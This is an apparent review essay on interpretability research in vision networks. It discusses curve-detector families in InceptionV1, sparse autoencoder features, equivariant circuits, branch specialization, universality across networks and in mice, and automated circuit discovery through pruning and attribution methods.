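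To test whether the leftover double curve was real or a fault in the autoencoder, Gorton trained two more autoencoders with a larger sparsity penalty, λ. As the penalty rose, the maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell, while those of the two single-curve features grew. This supports the idea that the double curve was a fault. It also means that the features the neuron appeared to be made of depended on λ, and a researcher who expects single curves will be tempted to stop at the value that produces them.

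Gorton called the paper "a very early report" and gave the examples without systematically counting how often the method succeeds. The tests cover only what the features respond to, so they don't show that later layers use the new curves.

### Newer dictionaries for vision models

An ordinary dictionary needs a separate entry for a curve at each orientation, although one description would cover the whole family. Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Group Equivariance Meets Mechanistic Interpretability*, try to store the shape once. Their encoder learns to produce the same features for an image and its rotated copies. A separate matrix **M** then converts the reconstructed activations for the upright image into those for the rotated one, so for *p* quarter turns:

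```
reconstruction = M^p · decoder( encoder( activations of the turned image ) )
```

They tested this on small networks trained to compress synthetic images of four shapes. A single matrix explained about 98.7% of the variance in the activations under rotation. In the convolutional network, assuming that the activations stayed the same under rotation explained only 5%. They then trained classifiers on 180 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a given shape was present in a given position. Classifiers that used the new autoencoder's reconstructions generally did better than those that used reconstructions from ordinary autoencoders, including one with four times as many features.

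The features discard orientation by design, so on their own they do worse at tasks that depend on it. The method also combines accuracy with sparsity less well than ordinary autoencoders do. Erdogan and Lucic left open whether one matrix would work as well in a large network. The curve family would also be a harder test, because its members aren't all quarter turns apart.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) examine how to tell whether a feature is interpretable in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They list three common faults: splitting, where several features share one concept; absorption, where a general feature misses some cases that specialized features cover; and composition, where concepts that often occur together merge into one feature.

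To detect such faults, Klotz and colleagues first find the group of features whose firing best matches a human label, such as "striped belly" on photographs of birds. They then use pairs of synthetic images that differ in one attribute. If a plain belly becomes striped, the features matched to stripes should switch on and those matched to plain bellies should switch off. They tested autoencoders trained on CLIP and on DINOv2, another image network. Larger dictionaries matched the labels better, but they offer more candidates for every label, so some will match by luck. They also tended to respond less reliably to the edits, and moderate-sized dictionaries gave the best compromise. The existing measures that the researchers tried could not reliably distinguish trained autoencoders from untrained ones.

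Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) reported less encouraging results in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. They used one program to describe patches of each image in words and a language model to guess from the descriptions what a feature responds to. The model then predicted the feature's activations on other images, and the score was the correlation between its predictions and the true values. Across 27 combinations of autoencoder, image network and dataset, the reconstructions explained 89% to 99% of the variance, but the average scores were low, from 0.02 to 0.43. Established measures of interpretability mostly did not agree with this score or with one another.

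I would not put much weight on the low scores alone.

The captions lose visual detail, so a clear feature can score badly if they omit what it responds to. Some of the autoencoders were also hardly sparse. In the standard kind, about half the features were active at once, compared with under 1% in the kind that scored highest. A survey of 16 people supported the scoring method, with a correlation of 0.62 between the model's scores and theirs, but it covered only two features and 14 usable images. The disagreement between measures is harder to dismiss, since researchers often report just one or two of them.

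Descriptions based on a feature's top photographs can also repeat the old mistake of calling a curve detector a clock detector. To avoid this, *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) proposes feeding a blank white image to a vision network, artificially turning up one feature, and having an attached language model describe what that feature detects. Because the image is blank, it contains nothing else that could be confused with the feature. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that a coherent set of top images doesn't establish that a feature influences the network's behaviour. Artificially turning up features also begins to address this gap.

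### Are these the right units?

Replacing neurons with dictionary features helps circuits research only if the features are better units than the neurons were. Elhage and colleagues favoured a working definition on which a feature is a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably give its own neuron. They admitted that this is slightly circular, and it is hard to apply to a network of fixed size. In practice, people make claims of quite different strength about a feature. Shi and colleagues distinguish six:

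1. The layer's activations carry some information about the feature.
2. A specified kind of decoder can recover its value accurately.
3. The method has found the feature's actual direction.
4. The network behaves the same when the reconstruction replaces the original activations.
5. Changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway.
6. An explanation in terms of features predicts the results of new interventions.

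Evidence for one of these claims doesn't necessarily support the next. Most of the evidence against the third comes from language models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In one case, autoencoders with 131,000 features shared only 30% of them. They concluded that the set of features an autoencoder learns is a useful way to break down activations, but shouldn't be treated as a complete list of what the network uses.

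Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a partial reply in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They found that the features that recur from run to run carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while each unstable feature matters little. The unstable features also reflect subspaces that are reproducible. Suppose a network stores some property in a plane. One autoencoder may describe the plane with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another with (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). None of the directions match, but the plane is the same. This is reassuring about the network but less so about circuit diagrams, because they need particular directions as their nodes.

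Dictionary size causes a similar problem. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) found that small dictionaries miss features that larger ones contain, but that features in a large dictionary often aren't basic units, because they break down into combinations of features from a smaller one. The paper suggested that researchers either look for basic units by other means or choose the dictionary size that suits the task.

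Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Korznikov's group froze parts of the autoencoder at their random starting values and trained the rest. These versions scored nearly the same as fully trained ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 on a test of how well verbal descriptions predict a feature's activity, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing the model's behaviour. Shi and colleagues caution that the unfrozen parts still learned something, and that a frozen decoder did much worse than trained ones in a different test, which used features to control a known language-model circuit. The experiment therefore gives more reason to doubt the scores than to doubt every dictionary.

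Accurate reconstruction isn't a reliable guide either, because a feature that explains variance improves reconstruction whether or not the network uses it. In another case that Shi and colleagues describe, a dictionary had 593 features for one direction that had almost no effect on a language model's output beyond the first position in the text. A dictionary trained to preserve the model's output had two features for that direction.

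Gorton's curve features are easier to check than most, because they can be compared with the known curve neurons. Each feature responds at one orientation, whereas a random mixture of curve neurons would usually respond at several scattered ones. Some of the features also respond at orientations missing from the known family. Another test, which Gorton's paper doesn't include, would be to examine the weights. If a new feature truly belongs to the family, its weights from the early curve detectors in mixed3a should form the same tangent pattern as its neighbours' weights, rotated to the missing angle.

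## How much hand work it took, and why it was possible

The Distill researchers expected their close study of the ten curve detectors in mixed3b to take a week, but it took months. They had worried that ten neurons were too narrow a subject for one article, but they ended up planning three, on how the neurons behave, how they are connected in the network, and how they compare across models. By then they thought a complete investigation would fill a book.

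Olah and colleagues spent only a few minutes on each of many other neurons in their catalogue of early layers. They wrote in 2020 that they had spent "thousands of hours" studying individual neurons, which was why they believed that most neurons, or at least most directions, are understandable.

Whether a group could study all 10,000 or so neurons of InceptionV1 depends on how carefully it studies each one. At five minutes per neuron, the network would take about 830 hours, or five months of one person's work. If the neurons came in families of ten and each family took three months, it would take 250 years. (The researchers said only "months", so three is a guess.) The 250-year estimate is too high, because the curve study also produced techniques that could speed up later studies. Still, the gap is so wide that the 3,000 neurons Olah said the group understood "quite well" can't all have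 been understood equally thoroughly.

The researchers weren't much troubled by this. They said they had understood the basics of the curve detectors at first glance, and that the same is usually true of other families of neurons. That is plausible, but a glance gives only a description, and much of what the researchers produced over months of work was evidence that the description was correct.

Crowdsourcing costs less than having researchers study neurons by hand, but it provides less information. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, estimated that a crowdsourced test of every neuron in GoogLeNet, with 30 participants for each of roughly 7,000 neurons, would need more than 200,000 responses and cost around $25,000. Such a test measures how well people can predict a neuron's response from example images, but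 it doesn't label the neurons or trace the weights between them.

### The steps that needed a person

Software did a good deal of the work at most steps, but people made the decisions.

| Step | What software did | What a person decided |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a neuron | Displayed optimized images and top photographs | Which neurons to study, and which belonged to one family |
| Finding what it responds to | Generated images and sampled photographs by activation | What the images had in common, and how to label unclear ones |
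| Tracing its inputs | Multiplied weights through the bottleneck and ranked the inputs | Which inputs to treat as a group, and where to stop |
| Explaining it | Drew the weights as maps | What computation the pattern of weights carries out |
| Testing the explanation | Recorded activations for new images | Which rival explanation to test, and how |

All of these decisions required human judgment. The Distill researchers called reading optimized images "a bit of a skill" and warned that newcomers might find them disorienting. Finding families of neurons meant poring over them, which Olah and colleagues said could take quite a bit of work. The explanation depended most on a person, who had to look at a grid of 25 numbers and recognize a row of tangent curves.

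### Pictures and short paths

The second step is easier in vision networks because a neuron's preferred input is an image, and people can recognize what is in an image within seconds. The same image can then label the neuron in every later diagram.

Zimmermann and colleagues tested how well such pictures help people predict what activates a neuron. They chose 84 neurons at random from each of nine networks and used the earlier task of choosing which of two new photographs activates a neuron more. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks. When the examples were photographs, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. Optimized images helped less than photographs in every network for which the researchers made them.

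The two new photographs in this test were the easiest possible pair, because they came from those that activate the neuron most and least in all of ImageNet. For two networks, the researchers repeated the test with less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of the neuron's activations. Scores dropped sharply, and with optimized images they came close to the 50% expected from guessing. Even the 80% may be inflated, because the participants also saw weakly activating examples, which allow the shortcut that Colin and colleagues later found.

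The participants had far less time and fewer tools than the Distill group, who could look at photographs from the whole range of activations. Still, the drop in scores confirms that the images that activate a neuron most strongly are a poor guide to its weaker responses.

The early layers are also close to the input, so researchers can trace a neuron's inputs back to the pixels in a few steps. Olah's figures for how many neurons the group understood fit this. If the group understood 80% of the 1,056 neurons in the first five layers, or about 845, and 3,000 neurons in all, it understood about 2,155 of the remaining 8,944, or 24%.

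The short paths are only one possible reason for the difference, since the researchers also started with the earliest layers and spent more time on them. But later neurons don't seem much harder to recognize. Zimmermann and colleagues found that in most of their networks, a layer's position hardly predicted how well people did on its neurons. In the two clear exceptions, both trained with CLIP on a much larger collection of images, people did better on later layers. So a neuron's depth probably affects how hard it is to trace more than how hard it is to name.

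### One detector for every position

A convolutional network uses the same weights at every position, so one explanation of a curve detector covers the whole image. If *a* and *b* are two neurons, and *p* and *q* are positions in their grids, then shifting both positions by the same amount *s* leaves the weight unchanged:

```
W( (p, a) → (q, b) ) = W( (p + s, a) → (q + s, b) )
```

Mixed3b has a 28 by 28 grid. Without this rule, its ten curve detectors would be 7,840 separate neurons, and a researcher would have to check whether they had all learned the same thing. The 25 weights between one early curve detector and one finished one would become 19,600, ignoring the edges of the image.

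A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position in an image. Olah and colleagues considered this one of the biggest and least discussed advantages they had over neuroscientists, who face tens of thousands of copies of each feature at different positions. They pointed out that a network without convolution learns the same edge filters repeatedly in different places. This is the most secure of the reasons the work was possible, because the designers built it into the network.

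### Equivariance

Families extend the same saving from position to rotation, colour and reflection. Here nobody imposed the copies, and training produced them anyway. The general term is equivariance. A function *f* is equivariant if, for every transformation *g* in some group of transformations,

```
f(g·x) = g·f(x)
```

For a network, *x* is an image and *f(x)* is a list of activations. On the left, *g* transforms the image before the network processes it. The result has to match the one on the right, where the network processes the original image and *g* then moves the activations to different neurons.

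For the curve family, *f(x)* lists the activations of the ten detectors at one position, and *g* is a turn by some multiple of 36 degrees. An invented example, with a turn of 36 degrees, looks like this:

```
f(x)   = (9, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 3)
f(g·x) = (3, 9, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)
```

Every activation has moved one place along, and the last has moved to the front. Invariance is the special case in which the activations don't change, so *f(g·x)* = *f(x)*.

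The real curve detectors satisfy the definition only approximately, and some families fit it worse. Olah and colleagues mention families with "holes", where a member is missing. They also count as families some sets of variations that hardly form a group in the mathematical sense, such as detectors of short-snouted and long-snouted dog heads. Other families have more structure than the curves. A colour-contrast neuron looks for one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other, so shifting its hues halfway round the colour wheel has the same effect as rotating it by 180 degrees.

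Rotated copies are most common in the early layers. Mirrored pairs become more prominent in the middle layers, including detectors of dog snouts and of S-shaped curves. Olah reported that removing the detector of right-facing heads with necks made the network misclassify animals facing right, which suggests that the left-facing detector can't replace it. Removing a detector is a cruder test than the weight editing that his group planned for the dog-head circuit.

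#### Three kinds of equivariant circuit

If the neurons in a family are rotated copies, the weights that build and use them should be too. Olah's group distinguished three cases:

- **Invariant to equivariant.** The inputs ignore rotation and the outputs don't. High-low frequency detectors, which apply differently rotated maps to the same two textures, are an example.
- **Equivariant to invariant.** Detectors of a green-purple contrast at several angles feed a neuron that responds to a green centre surrounded by purple. The weights have the same pattern as in the first case, with inputs and outputs exchanged.
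- **Equivariant to equivariant.** Both ends change, so the weights depend on the relation between them. A neuron that detects a coloured centre receives excitation from an earlier neuron with the same hue and inhibition from those with slightly different hues. Very different hues have weights near zero in later layers, where the network has already told them apart.

A circuit can be classified differently for different transformations. When colour-contrast neurons feed line detectors, both kinds of neuron come in rotated versions, so the circuit is equivariant to equivariant for rotation. The colour-contrast neurons also come in versions for different hues, but the line detectors treat all hues alike, so the circuit is equivariant to invariant for hue.

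All three cases follow one rule. If *T* replaces every neuron with its transformed counterpart, then

```
W(a → b) = W( T(a) → T(b) )
```

In a convolutional layer, rotation also turns the grid of weights. Otherwise, the rule has the same form as the one for position.

#### From 100 kernels to ten relations

Suppose there are ten early curve detectors and ten finished ones, both spaced 36 degrees apart. Every early detector connects to every finished one through a 5×5 kernel, which makes 100 kernels and 2,500 weights. If the detectors are numbered from 0 to 9 and equivariance holds exactly, then

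```
K(i → j) = K(0 → j − i), turned by i steps of 36 degrees
```

where *j* − *i* wraps round the circle. It has only ten possible values, so ten kernels determine all 100.

| Difference in orientation | Number of kernels | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 10 | Excitation along the curve |
| 36° either way | 20 | Excitation, often stronger on the better-matched side |
| 72°, 108° or 144° either way | 60 | A change from excitation to inhibition |
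| 180° | 10 | Inhibition along the curve |

The kernel for a difference of 36 degrees clockwise should also be the mirror image of the kernel for 36 degrees anticlockwise. If mirror images count as one, six relations are enough.

The actual reduction in work is smaller. A square grid lines up with itself only after quarter turns, so a kernel rotated by 36 degrees can only roughly match another. The actual detectors aren't evenly spaced in orientation either. Olah and colleagues also acknowledged that one neuron in a family may be wired slightly differently or have a small exception, which a researcher who treats it as a copy will miss.

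The published examples also show equivariance in its cleanest form. The four curve detectors described earlier are 90 degrees apart, a spacing at which the kernels fit the grid exactly. The researchers chose the hue neurons because their circuit is straightforward, and mentioned that others, which respond to a range of hues such as yellow to red, have more complicated weights. The first-layer filters in the article come from a different version of InceptionV1, chosen because its weights are cleaner.

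The researchers disclosed each of these choices, and it is fine to teach from clear examples. But readers can't tell from the examples how many of a layer's kernels follow the rule, or how closely. Researchers could test this by replacing all the curve kernels with rotated copies of ten templates and measuring how much the activations change on photographs.

#### A network forced to have rotated copies

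Olah and colleagues tested the idea in another way. If curves naturally come in rotated families, a network that has to make rotated copies of its features should also learn curves. They trained such a network, roughly based on InceptionV1, on ImageNet. Half of its neurons had to come in sets of 16 rotations, 22.5 degrees apart, and the other half had to be invariant to rotation.

In mixed3b, the new network had counterparts of several large families from InceptionV1: curve detectors, boundary detectors, detectors of parted fur, and detectors of divots, which are sharp curves sticking out of a shape. The researchers considered this a successful, non-trivial prediction.

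The prediction about which features would fill the families was fairly successful, given that the design would have allowed quite different ones. The existence of the families isn't evidence for it, because the design guaranteed 16 copies of any oriented feature. The match is also only qualitative, and someone who knows InceptionV1 well could probably find a few familiar features in most vision networks. The network's accuracy was "abysmal", which the researchers attributed to a lack of tuning. Curve detectors can therefore form in a poor classifier, but the experiment can't show that forced equivariance would give a network that is both easier to understand and worth using.

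#### A theorem about symmetric layers

Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, proved that under certain conditions symmetric weights are unavoidable. If a whole network is equivariant, then each of its layers is equivariant too, for some way of transforming the activations in between. The argument is easiest to follow for a classifier that gives the same answer for every image and its mirror image:

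1. Mirror the filters in the first layer instead of the image. The first layer's activations are the same either way.
2. The classifier gives the same answer for an image and its mirror image, so the network with mirrored filters computes exactly the same function as the original.
3. Assume that two sets of weights can compute the same function only if they differ in the order of their neurons.
4. The mirrored filters must then be the original filters in a different order. Each filter is either its own mirror image or has a mirrored partner, and the next layer's weights must match the reordering.

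The first step requires an adjunction property, which lets one move a transformation of the image into the weights. A more general version covers convolutional networks and rotated images. The third step assumes identifiability. The theorem requires only a weak form of this assumption, which applies after removing neurons that do nothing or duplicate others. This form also allows some changes besides reordering, such as flipping a neuron's sign, where the activation function permits them.

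Mathematicians have proved identifiability for some activation functions, including the hyperbolic tangent, but not for deep networks with ReLUs. One obstacle is that ReLU(*z*) − ReLU(−*z*) = *z*, so two neurons with opposite weights can together pass a signal through unchanged, which gives the network more ways to compute the same function. InceptionV1 uses ReLUs, so these proofs don't yet apply to it.

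Shahverdi and colleagues illustrated both situations with small networks trained on CIFAR10, a set of tiny photographs. For the second half of training, they added a penalty for treating an image and its mirror image differently. With the hyperbolic tangent as the nonlinearity, the first-layer filters were largely symmetric or came in mirrored pairs, some with the sign reversed. When a network trained to reproduce its input used GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, many of its filters were instead paired with their negatives. Such pairs let the signal bypass the nonlinearity.

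The theorem also fits dog heads better than curves. A mirrored photograph of a terrier still shows a terrier, so a good classifier should be nearly invariant to mirroring. Nobody trained InceptionV1 to give the same answer for upside-down photographs, so the theorem's starting condition fails for rotation. The curve family more likely exists because small patches of photographs contain edges at every angle, even though the photographs are upright. This would also explain why rotated copies become less common in later layers, whose neurons respond to larger parts of the image.

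### Specialized branches

Related neurons also tend to sit in the same part of the network. In *Branch Specialization*, Voss and colleagues (2021) examined how families of neurons are distributed across the four parallel branches of an Inception module. All nine neurons in mixed3a that distinguish black and white from colour are in the 5×5 branch, which has 32 of the layer's 256 neurons. All 30 curve-related neurons in mixed3b are in that layer's 5×5 branch, which has 96 of its 480 neurons.

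If features fell into branches at random, the chance of the first result would be roughly (1/8)⁹, or less than one in 100 million, and the chance of the second would be about (1/5)³⁰, or less than one in 10²⁰. The researchers presumably chose these families because the pattern was striking, which makes these figures too low, but they would still be small after any reasonable correction.

Besides chance, filter size might explain why the 5×5 branch specializes in curves, since it has the largest filters. The researchers replied that mixed3a has similar features at the same scale, yet its 5×5 branch specializes in colour and contains no curves. They suspected a feedback loop in training. Once the first half of a branch has some curve features, the second half can use them, which favours more curve features in the first half.

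The pattern may exist even without branches. The researchers analysed which neurons in the first two convolutional layers of ordinary versions of InceptionV1 have large weights between them. The strongest division was between colour and black and white, and the second seemed to be between high and low frequency. They expected a first layer split into four branches to separate by both. They built a small network to check this, and its branches divided roughly as expected. One handled fine black-and-white patterns, one handled coarser and mostly black-and-white patterns, and two handled colour at different frequencies.

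The designers of AlexNet, an influential classifier from 2012, split its first two layers across two processors. One half learned black-and-white edges and the other learned colour, and the same division appears when researchers retrain AlexNet or train it on other photographs. In the later layers, though, the specialization is so subtle that Voss and colleagues weren't confident it was real. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* reports examples of specialization in layers mixed4a to mixed4e, and suggests that similar features appear in branches with the same filter size from layer to layer.

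Branch specialization gives someone tracing a circuit by hand fewer neurons to search, because the neurons related to a curve neuron are probably in the same branch. To benefit from this, researchers need to be able to browse the neurons. Olah noticed branch specialization only because a colleague, Ludwig Schubert, had built a tool for looking through a layer's neurons.

### The same features in other networks

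This hand work would be more useful if other networks contained the same features, because researchers could reuse the names and look for connections they already knew. High-low frequency detectors recur in several other classifiers, and Olah and colleagues also found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They saw some early features recur in networks trained on Places365, a dataset of scenes.

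They called this evidence anecdotal and described what better evidence would require. Researchers would first have to characterize several features carefully and show that the same features, not just correlated ones, form in many networks. For example, a detector of fur and a detector of dogs' bodies are different features but can fire on nearly the same photographs. Researchers would then have to find the same features over several layers of each network and show that the weights between them have the same structure.

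The third planned curve article was meant to compare models, but Distill's contents page for the series doesn't list it. Olah also described a known exception to universality, saying that some networks trained to play Atari games seem largely not to learn features that track meaningful properties. Universality may therefore hold for early features in networks trained on photographs but not across tasks.

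#### A similar feature in mice

In 2020, Olah and colleagues wrote that finding a previously unknown feature in animals after an artificial network had predicted it would be extremely strong evidence for universality. Neuroscientists had suggested that high-low frequency detectors might be such a feature. Ding, Tran and colleagues have since reported something similar in mice, in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026).

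Researchers showed 5,100 photographs to awake mice while recording thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex, and trained convolutional networks to predict each neuron's response. They then used these models to generate 20 images for each neuron. The images were as different from one another as possible, but each was predicted to produce at least 85% of the neuron's strongest response. When the researchers showed such images to the same mice the next day, the neurons responded at about 75% of their strongest level, below the prediction.

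In many neurons, the receptive field had two parts. One part responded to almost any piece of a particular texture, while the other needed a fixed pattern. In 77% of neurons, the texture part had the higher frequency. The neurons responded to new images built from this two-part description 86% as strongly as they did to the original images, but only 31% as strongly to images made of texture alone.

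To test whether the neurons might detect object boundaries, the researchers filled bird outlines and their backgrounds with stripes and showed the images to the models. For 99.1% of the modelled neurons, the best image contained a boundary. The stripes on the two sides differed only in frequency for 39.2% of the neurons, only in angle for 21.6%, and in both for 38.3%.

This is the best evidence so far that the high-low frequency family isn't unique to artificial networks, but the features don't match exactly. InceptionV1's detectors respond to fine textures in general on one side and smooth areas on the other, while the mouse neurons prefer a specific texture and a specific pattern. Swapping in another neuron's texture reduced their responses to 74%. The test with striped birds also relied on the models, which are convolutional networks and might share some of InceptionV1's biases. The tests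 on living mice make this less of a concern for the two-part structure than for the preference for boundaries.

Ding and colleagues also used a map of the connections in one mouse's visual cortex and found that neurons receiving a connection tended to be more invariant than the neurons sending it. This resembles the step from equivariant to invariant features in InceptionV1, but it is only a general trend, well short of the matching weights that Olah and colleagues wanted to see.

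### Newer and larger networks

InceptionV1 was already old when the Distill group studied it. Many later networks have residual connections, which add each block of layers' output to a running total that all later blocks can use. *Branch Specialization* points out that one can view these blocks as parallel branches, and in very deep networks such as ResNet-152 they seem to specialize. But the running total mixes the output of many blocks, so its channels are likely to be unusually polysemantic. The article recommends studying the neurons inside the blocks instead.

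That helps more with naming neurons than with tracing the connections between them. In a plain chain of 16 blocks, a researcher has 15 sets of weights to examine, one between each pair of neighbours. With residual connections, every block can directly affect every later one, so there are 120 pairs of blocks to examine.

Zimmermann and colleagues compared nine networks and found that neither larger networks nor larger training sets made individual neurons easier for people to predict, even though a larger network has more room to give each feature its own neuron. The networks ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and their training sets from about one million to 400 million images. No newer network did better than GoogLeNet, and the two most modern designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, did slightly worse.

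The differences were small enough that the researchers called them practically irrelevant, so InceptionV1 doesn't seem to have been an unusually lucky choice for studying single neurons. But the newer networks have many more neurons. At the same cost per neuron, using crowdsourced participants to test a network with ten times as many neurons as GoogLeNet would cost about $250,000, and the tracing would still have to be done.

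## Automating the search for circuits

Programs now do most of the tracing, and some of the testing, that researchers did by hand on InceptionV1. Many are modelled on ACDC, a method for language models. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) presented it in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* as a way to automate one step, finding the part of a network that carries out a behaviour someone has already specified. ACDC removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal noticeably changes the output. In the language model GPT-2 Small, it kept 68 of 32,000 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

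Programs for vision networks need different starting points. Some start from a neuron, others from a set of photographs or a single one.

### Pruning to the connections one neuron needs

Engineers prune networks to reduce the computation needed to run them, removing weights that hardly affect accuracy and then retraining what is left. Hamblin and colleagues instead pruned a network to preserve the activations of one chosen neuron. They didn't retrain, because they wanted a circuit that the network already contained. They removed whole kernels, the small grids of weights that each connect one neuron to another. Each arrow in a Distill circuit diagram also represents one kernel.

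Nobody can try every possible subset of kernels, so the program scores each kernel separately:

```
score = average over positions of | a · ∂f/∂a |
```

Here *a* is the amount the kernel adds to the next neuron's total at one position, and *f* is the target neuron's activation. The derivative measures how much *f* would change if *a* changed slightly, so the product estimates how much *f* would drop without the kernel.

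The size of a kernel's weight isn't enough to judge how much the kernel matters to the target. In an invented example, one kernel has a weight of 5 and feeds a neuron that reaches the target through a weight of 0.01. A second kernel has a weight of 0.5, and its neuron reaches the target through a weight of 2. If both inputs have an activation of 2, the first kernel scores 2 × 5 × 0.01 = 0.1 and the second scores 2 × 0.5 × 2 = 2, so the first matters a twentieth as much despite its larger weight.

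The whole procedure is short:

1. Choose a neuron and run 2,000 ImageNet photographs through the network, two from each category.
2. Score every upstream kernel on each photograph and add up its scores.
3. Keep the highest-scoring kernels and set the rest to zero, at 13 levels from 99% kept to 0.1% kept.
4. Run the photographs again and correlate the neuron's new activations with the original ones.

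Hamblin and colleagues tried this on 60 randomly chosen neurons in each of AlexNet, VGG11, Inception, ResNet18 and a version of AlexNet trained to have many near-zero kernels. In all five networks, pruning by derivative-based scores preserved the neurons' activations better than pruning by weight size. They then pruned a circuit for each of the 896 neurons in AlexNet's last three convolutional layers. In the sparsely trained version, every neuron's activations kept a correlation above 0.99 with their original values after half its upstream kernels were removed. Under heavier pruning, the results varied widely between neurons, and some kept a high correlation with only one kernel in a thousand left.

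One of the smallest circuits belongs to neuron 56 of AlexNet's third convolutional layer. The program reduced the neuron's 12,864 upstream kernels to 13, few enough to diagram the whole computation from the pixels to the neuron. By following the thickest arrows in the diagram, the researchers concluded that the neuron mostly checks for a magenta dot to the right of centre. In its ordinary feature visualization, the neuron appears to detect something far more complicated.

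However, a circuit could get a perfect correlation score of 1 while reproducing every activation at only a tenth of its strength. Because the researchers took the absolute value of the correlation, a circuit that reversed every sign would also score 1. Either change would make later layers behave quite differently. A high score means that the original activations are easy to recover from the circuit's, which is enough for studying one neuron but not for putting the circuit back into the network.

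#### Splitting one neuron's circuit

Since the scores depend on the photographs, different photographs can give different circuits for the same neuron. Hamblin and colleagues used this to study a polysemantic neuron in the sparsely trained AlexNet. The neuron fires for terriers' faces and for metal cylinders with horizontal lines. If the two shared a hidden property, a circuit pruned to preserve the response to terriers should also preserve the response to cylinders.

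The neuron's two responses depended on different circuits. When the researchers removed kernels from either circuit, the other response suffered after far fewer removals than the circuit's own response did. The two circuits shared most of their first-layer kernels and diverged after that. As a control, the researchers split the same images at random into two mixed halves, and the resulting circuits were nearly identical. PURE, described earlier, also separates a neuron's meanings by its inputs, but it covers only the layer directly below, while here the researchers traced the separation through the whole network.

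They also analyzed a neuron that detects concentric circles. They drew quarter-circle arcs at many sizes and angles, chose one that excited the neuron strongly, and pruned the network to preserve that response. The resulting circuit still responded to arcs of other sizes but no longer to arcs at other angles. A circuit for a different angle shared less than 10% of its kernels with the first. Right-angled corners inhibited the neuron, again through separate circuits for different angles. This is good evidence that the neuron detects circles by combining their parts and is inhibited by squares, though the researchers had to think of testing corners themselves.

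### When a circuit outscores the network

In the conference abstract *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle (2025) extended this approach to AlexNet's 1,000 output units, one for each category. They introduced a measure called circuit substitution accuracy. The abstract doesn't give a formula, but the name suggests that they replace the full computation of one output unit with the pruned circuit and measure how well the classifier then recognizes that category.

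For the median category, 5.0% of the connections were enough to reach 85% of the unpruned network's score. Pruning often raised the score above that of the unpruned network. The median peak was 188% of the unpruned score, with a median of 13.3% of connections left. If the score is ordinary accuracy, which can't exceed 100%, a category that reached 188% must have started at 53% or lower. The gain would then come from photographs that the full network gets wrong.

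Andrade and colleagues hypothesize that the full network uses inhibition to settle competition between categories, and that pruning removes some of the inhibition. Here is how that could work, with invented scores for a terrier output that receives inhibition from features of foxes:

| Photograph | Excitation of terrier output | Inhibition | Terrier score, full | Fox score | Full network | Terrier score, pruned | With pruned circuit |
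|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox-like terrier | 8 | −5 | 3 | 4 | fox | 8 | terrier |
| Fox | 6 | −5 | 1 | 5 | fox | 6 | terrier |

Without inhibition, the classifier labels the terrier correctly, but it also labels the fox a terrier. If accuracy is measured only on photographs of the circuit's own category, as it was for the certified circuits, the score includes the gain but not the new mistake. This explanation is plausible and fits the inhibition between rival features that the Distill group found in InceptionV1. One could test it by restoring only the inhibitory connections and checking whether the score falls back.

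The overlap between circuits for different categories ranged from under 1% to over 99%, so some categories run almost entirely on shared connections.

### Starting from a set of photographs

Pruning to one neuron requires someone to have picked the neuron. Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, started instead from photographs of a concept, such as cars. Their method, Cross-Layer Attribution, was an early attempt to bring automatic search from language models to vision. For a neuron *m* and a neuron *n* in the next layer, it calculates

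```
attribution(m → n) = average over images of |a_m| · ∂‖a_n‖/∂a_m
```

where ‖a_n‖ is the overall size of *n*'s grid of activations. The score is high if *m* fires strongly on these photographs and *n* is sensitive to it. The program then builds the circuit:

1. In the earliest layer, select the *k* neurons with the highest total attribution to the whole next layer.
2. In each later layer, select the *k* neurons that receive the most attribution from the neurons already selected.
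3. Go back through the layers, selecting again in each one the neurons with the most attribution to the selected neurons above.
4. Go forward again, and repeat both sweeps until the selection stops changing.

The sweeps remove neurons that looked important at first but have little connection to the rest of the circuit.

Rajaram and colleagues ran the method on InceptionV1 with 100 photographs of cabs, minivans, pickups and sports cars, selecting five neurons in each of three layers. The selected neurons included all four from the car circuit that Olah and colleagues had found by hand, and the rest also responded to cars. Recovering a known circuit is a useful check, but because all the photographs were of cars, the method couldn't show whether any of these neurons also fires for dogs. Someone still had to check by looking at the photographs that activate each neuron most.

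#### A network with a known hierarchy

For a stricter test, the researchers retrained InceptionV1 on composite images called CatFish. Each image shows objects from two ImageNet categories side by side on a plain background and is labeled with both, such as "tabby-pajama". A network can solve the task by detecting each object separately and combining the results, so the researchers knew which intermediate concepts to look for.

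Researchers tested Cross-Layer Attribution by using it to find a circuit for each concept from 25 images and then blocking that circuit. They set the neurons in the circuit's first layer to zero and let that change affect only the circuit's neurons in the next layer. Blocking random neurons, or those with the largest weights, made almost no difference to accuracy. Blocking the most active neurons reduced accuracy on images with the concept, and blocking the Cross-Layer Attribution circuits reduced it much more.

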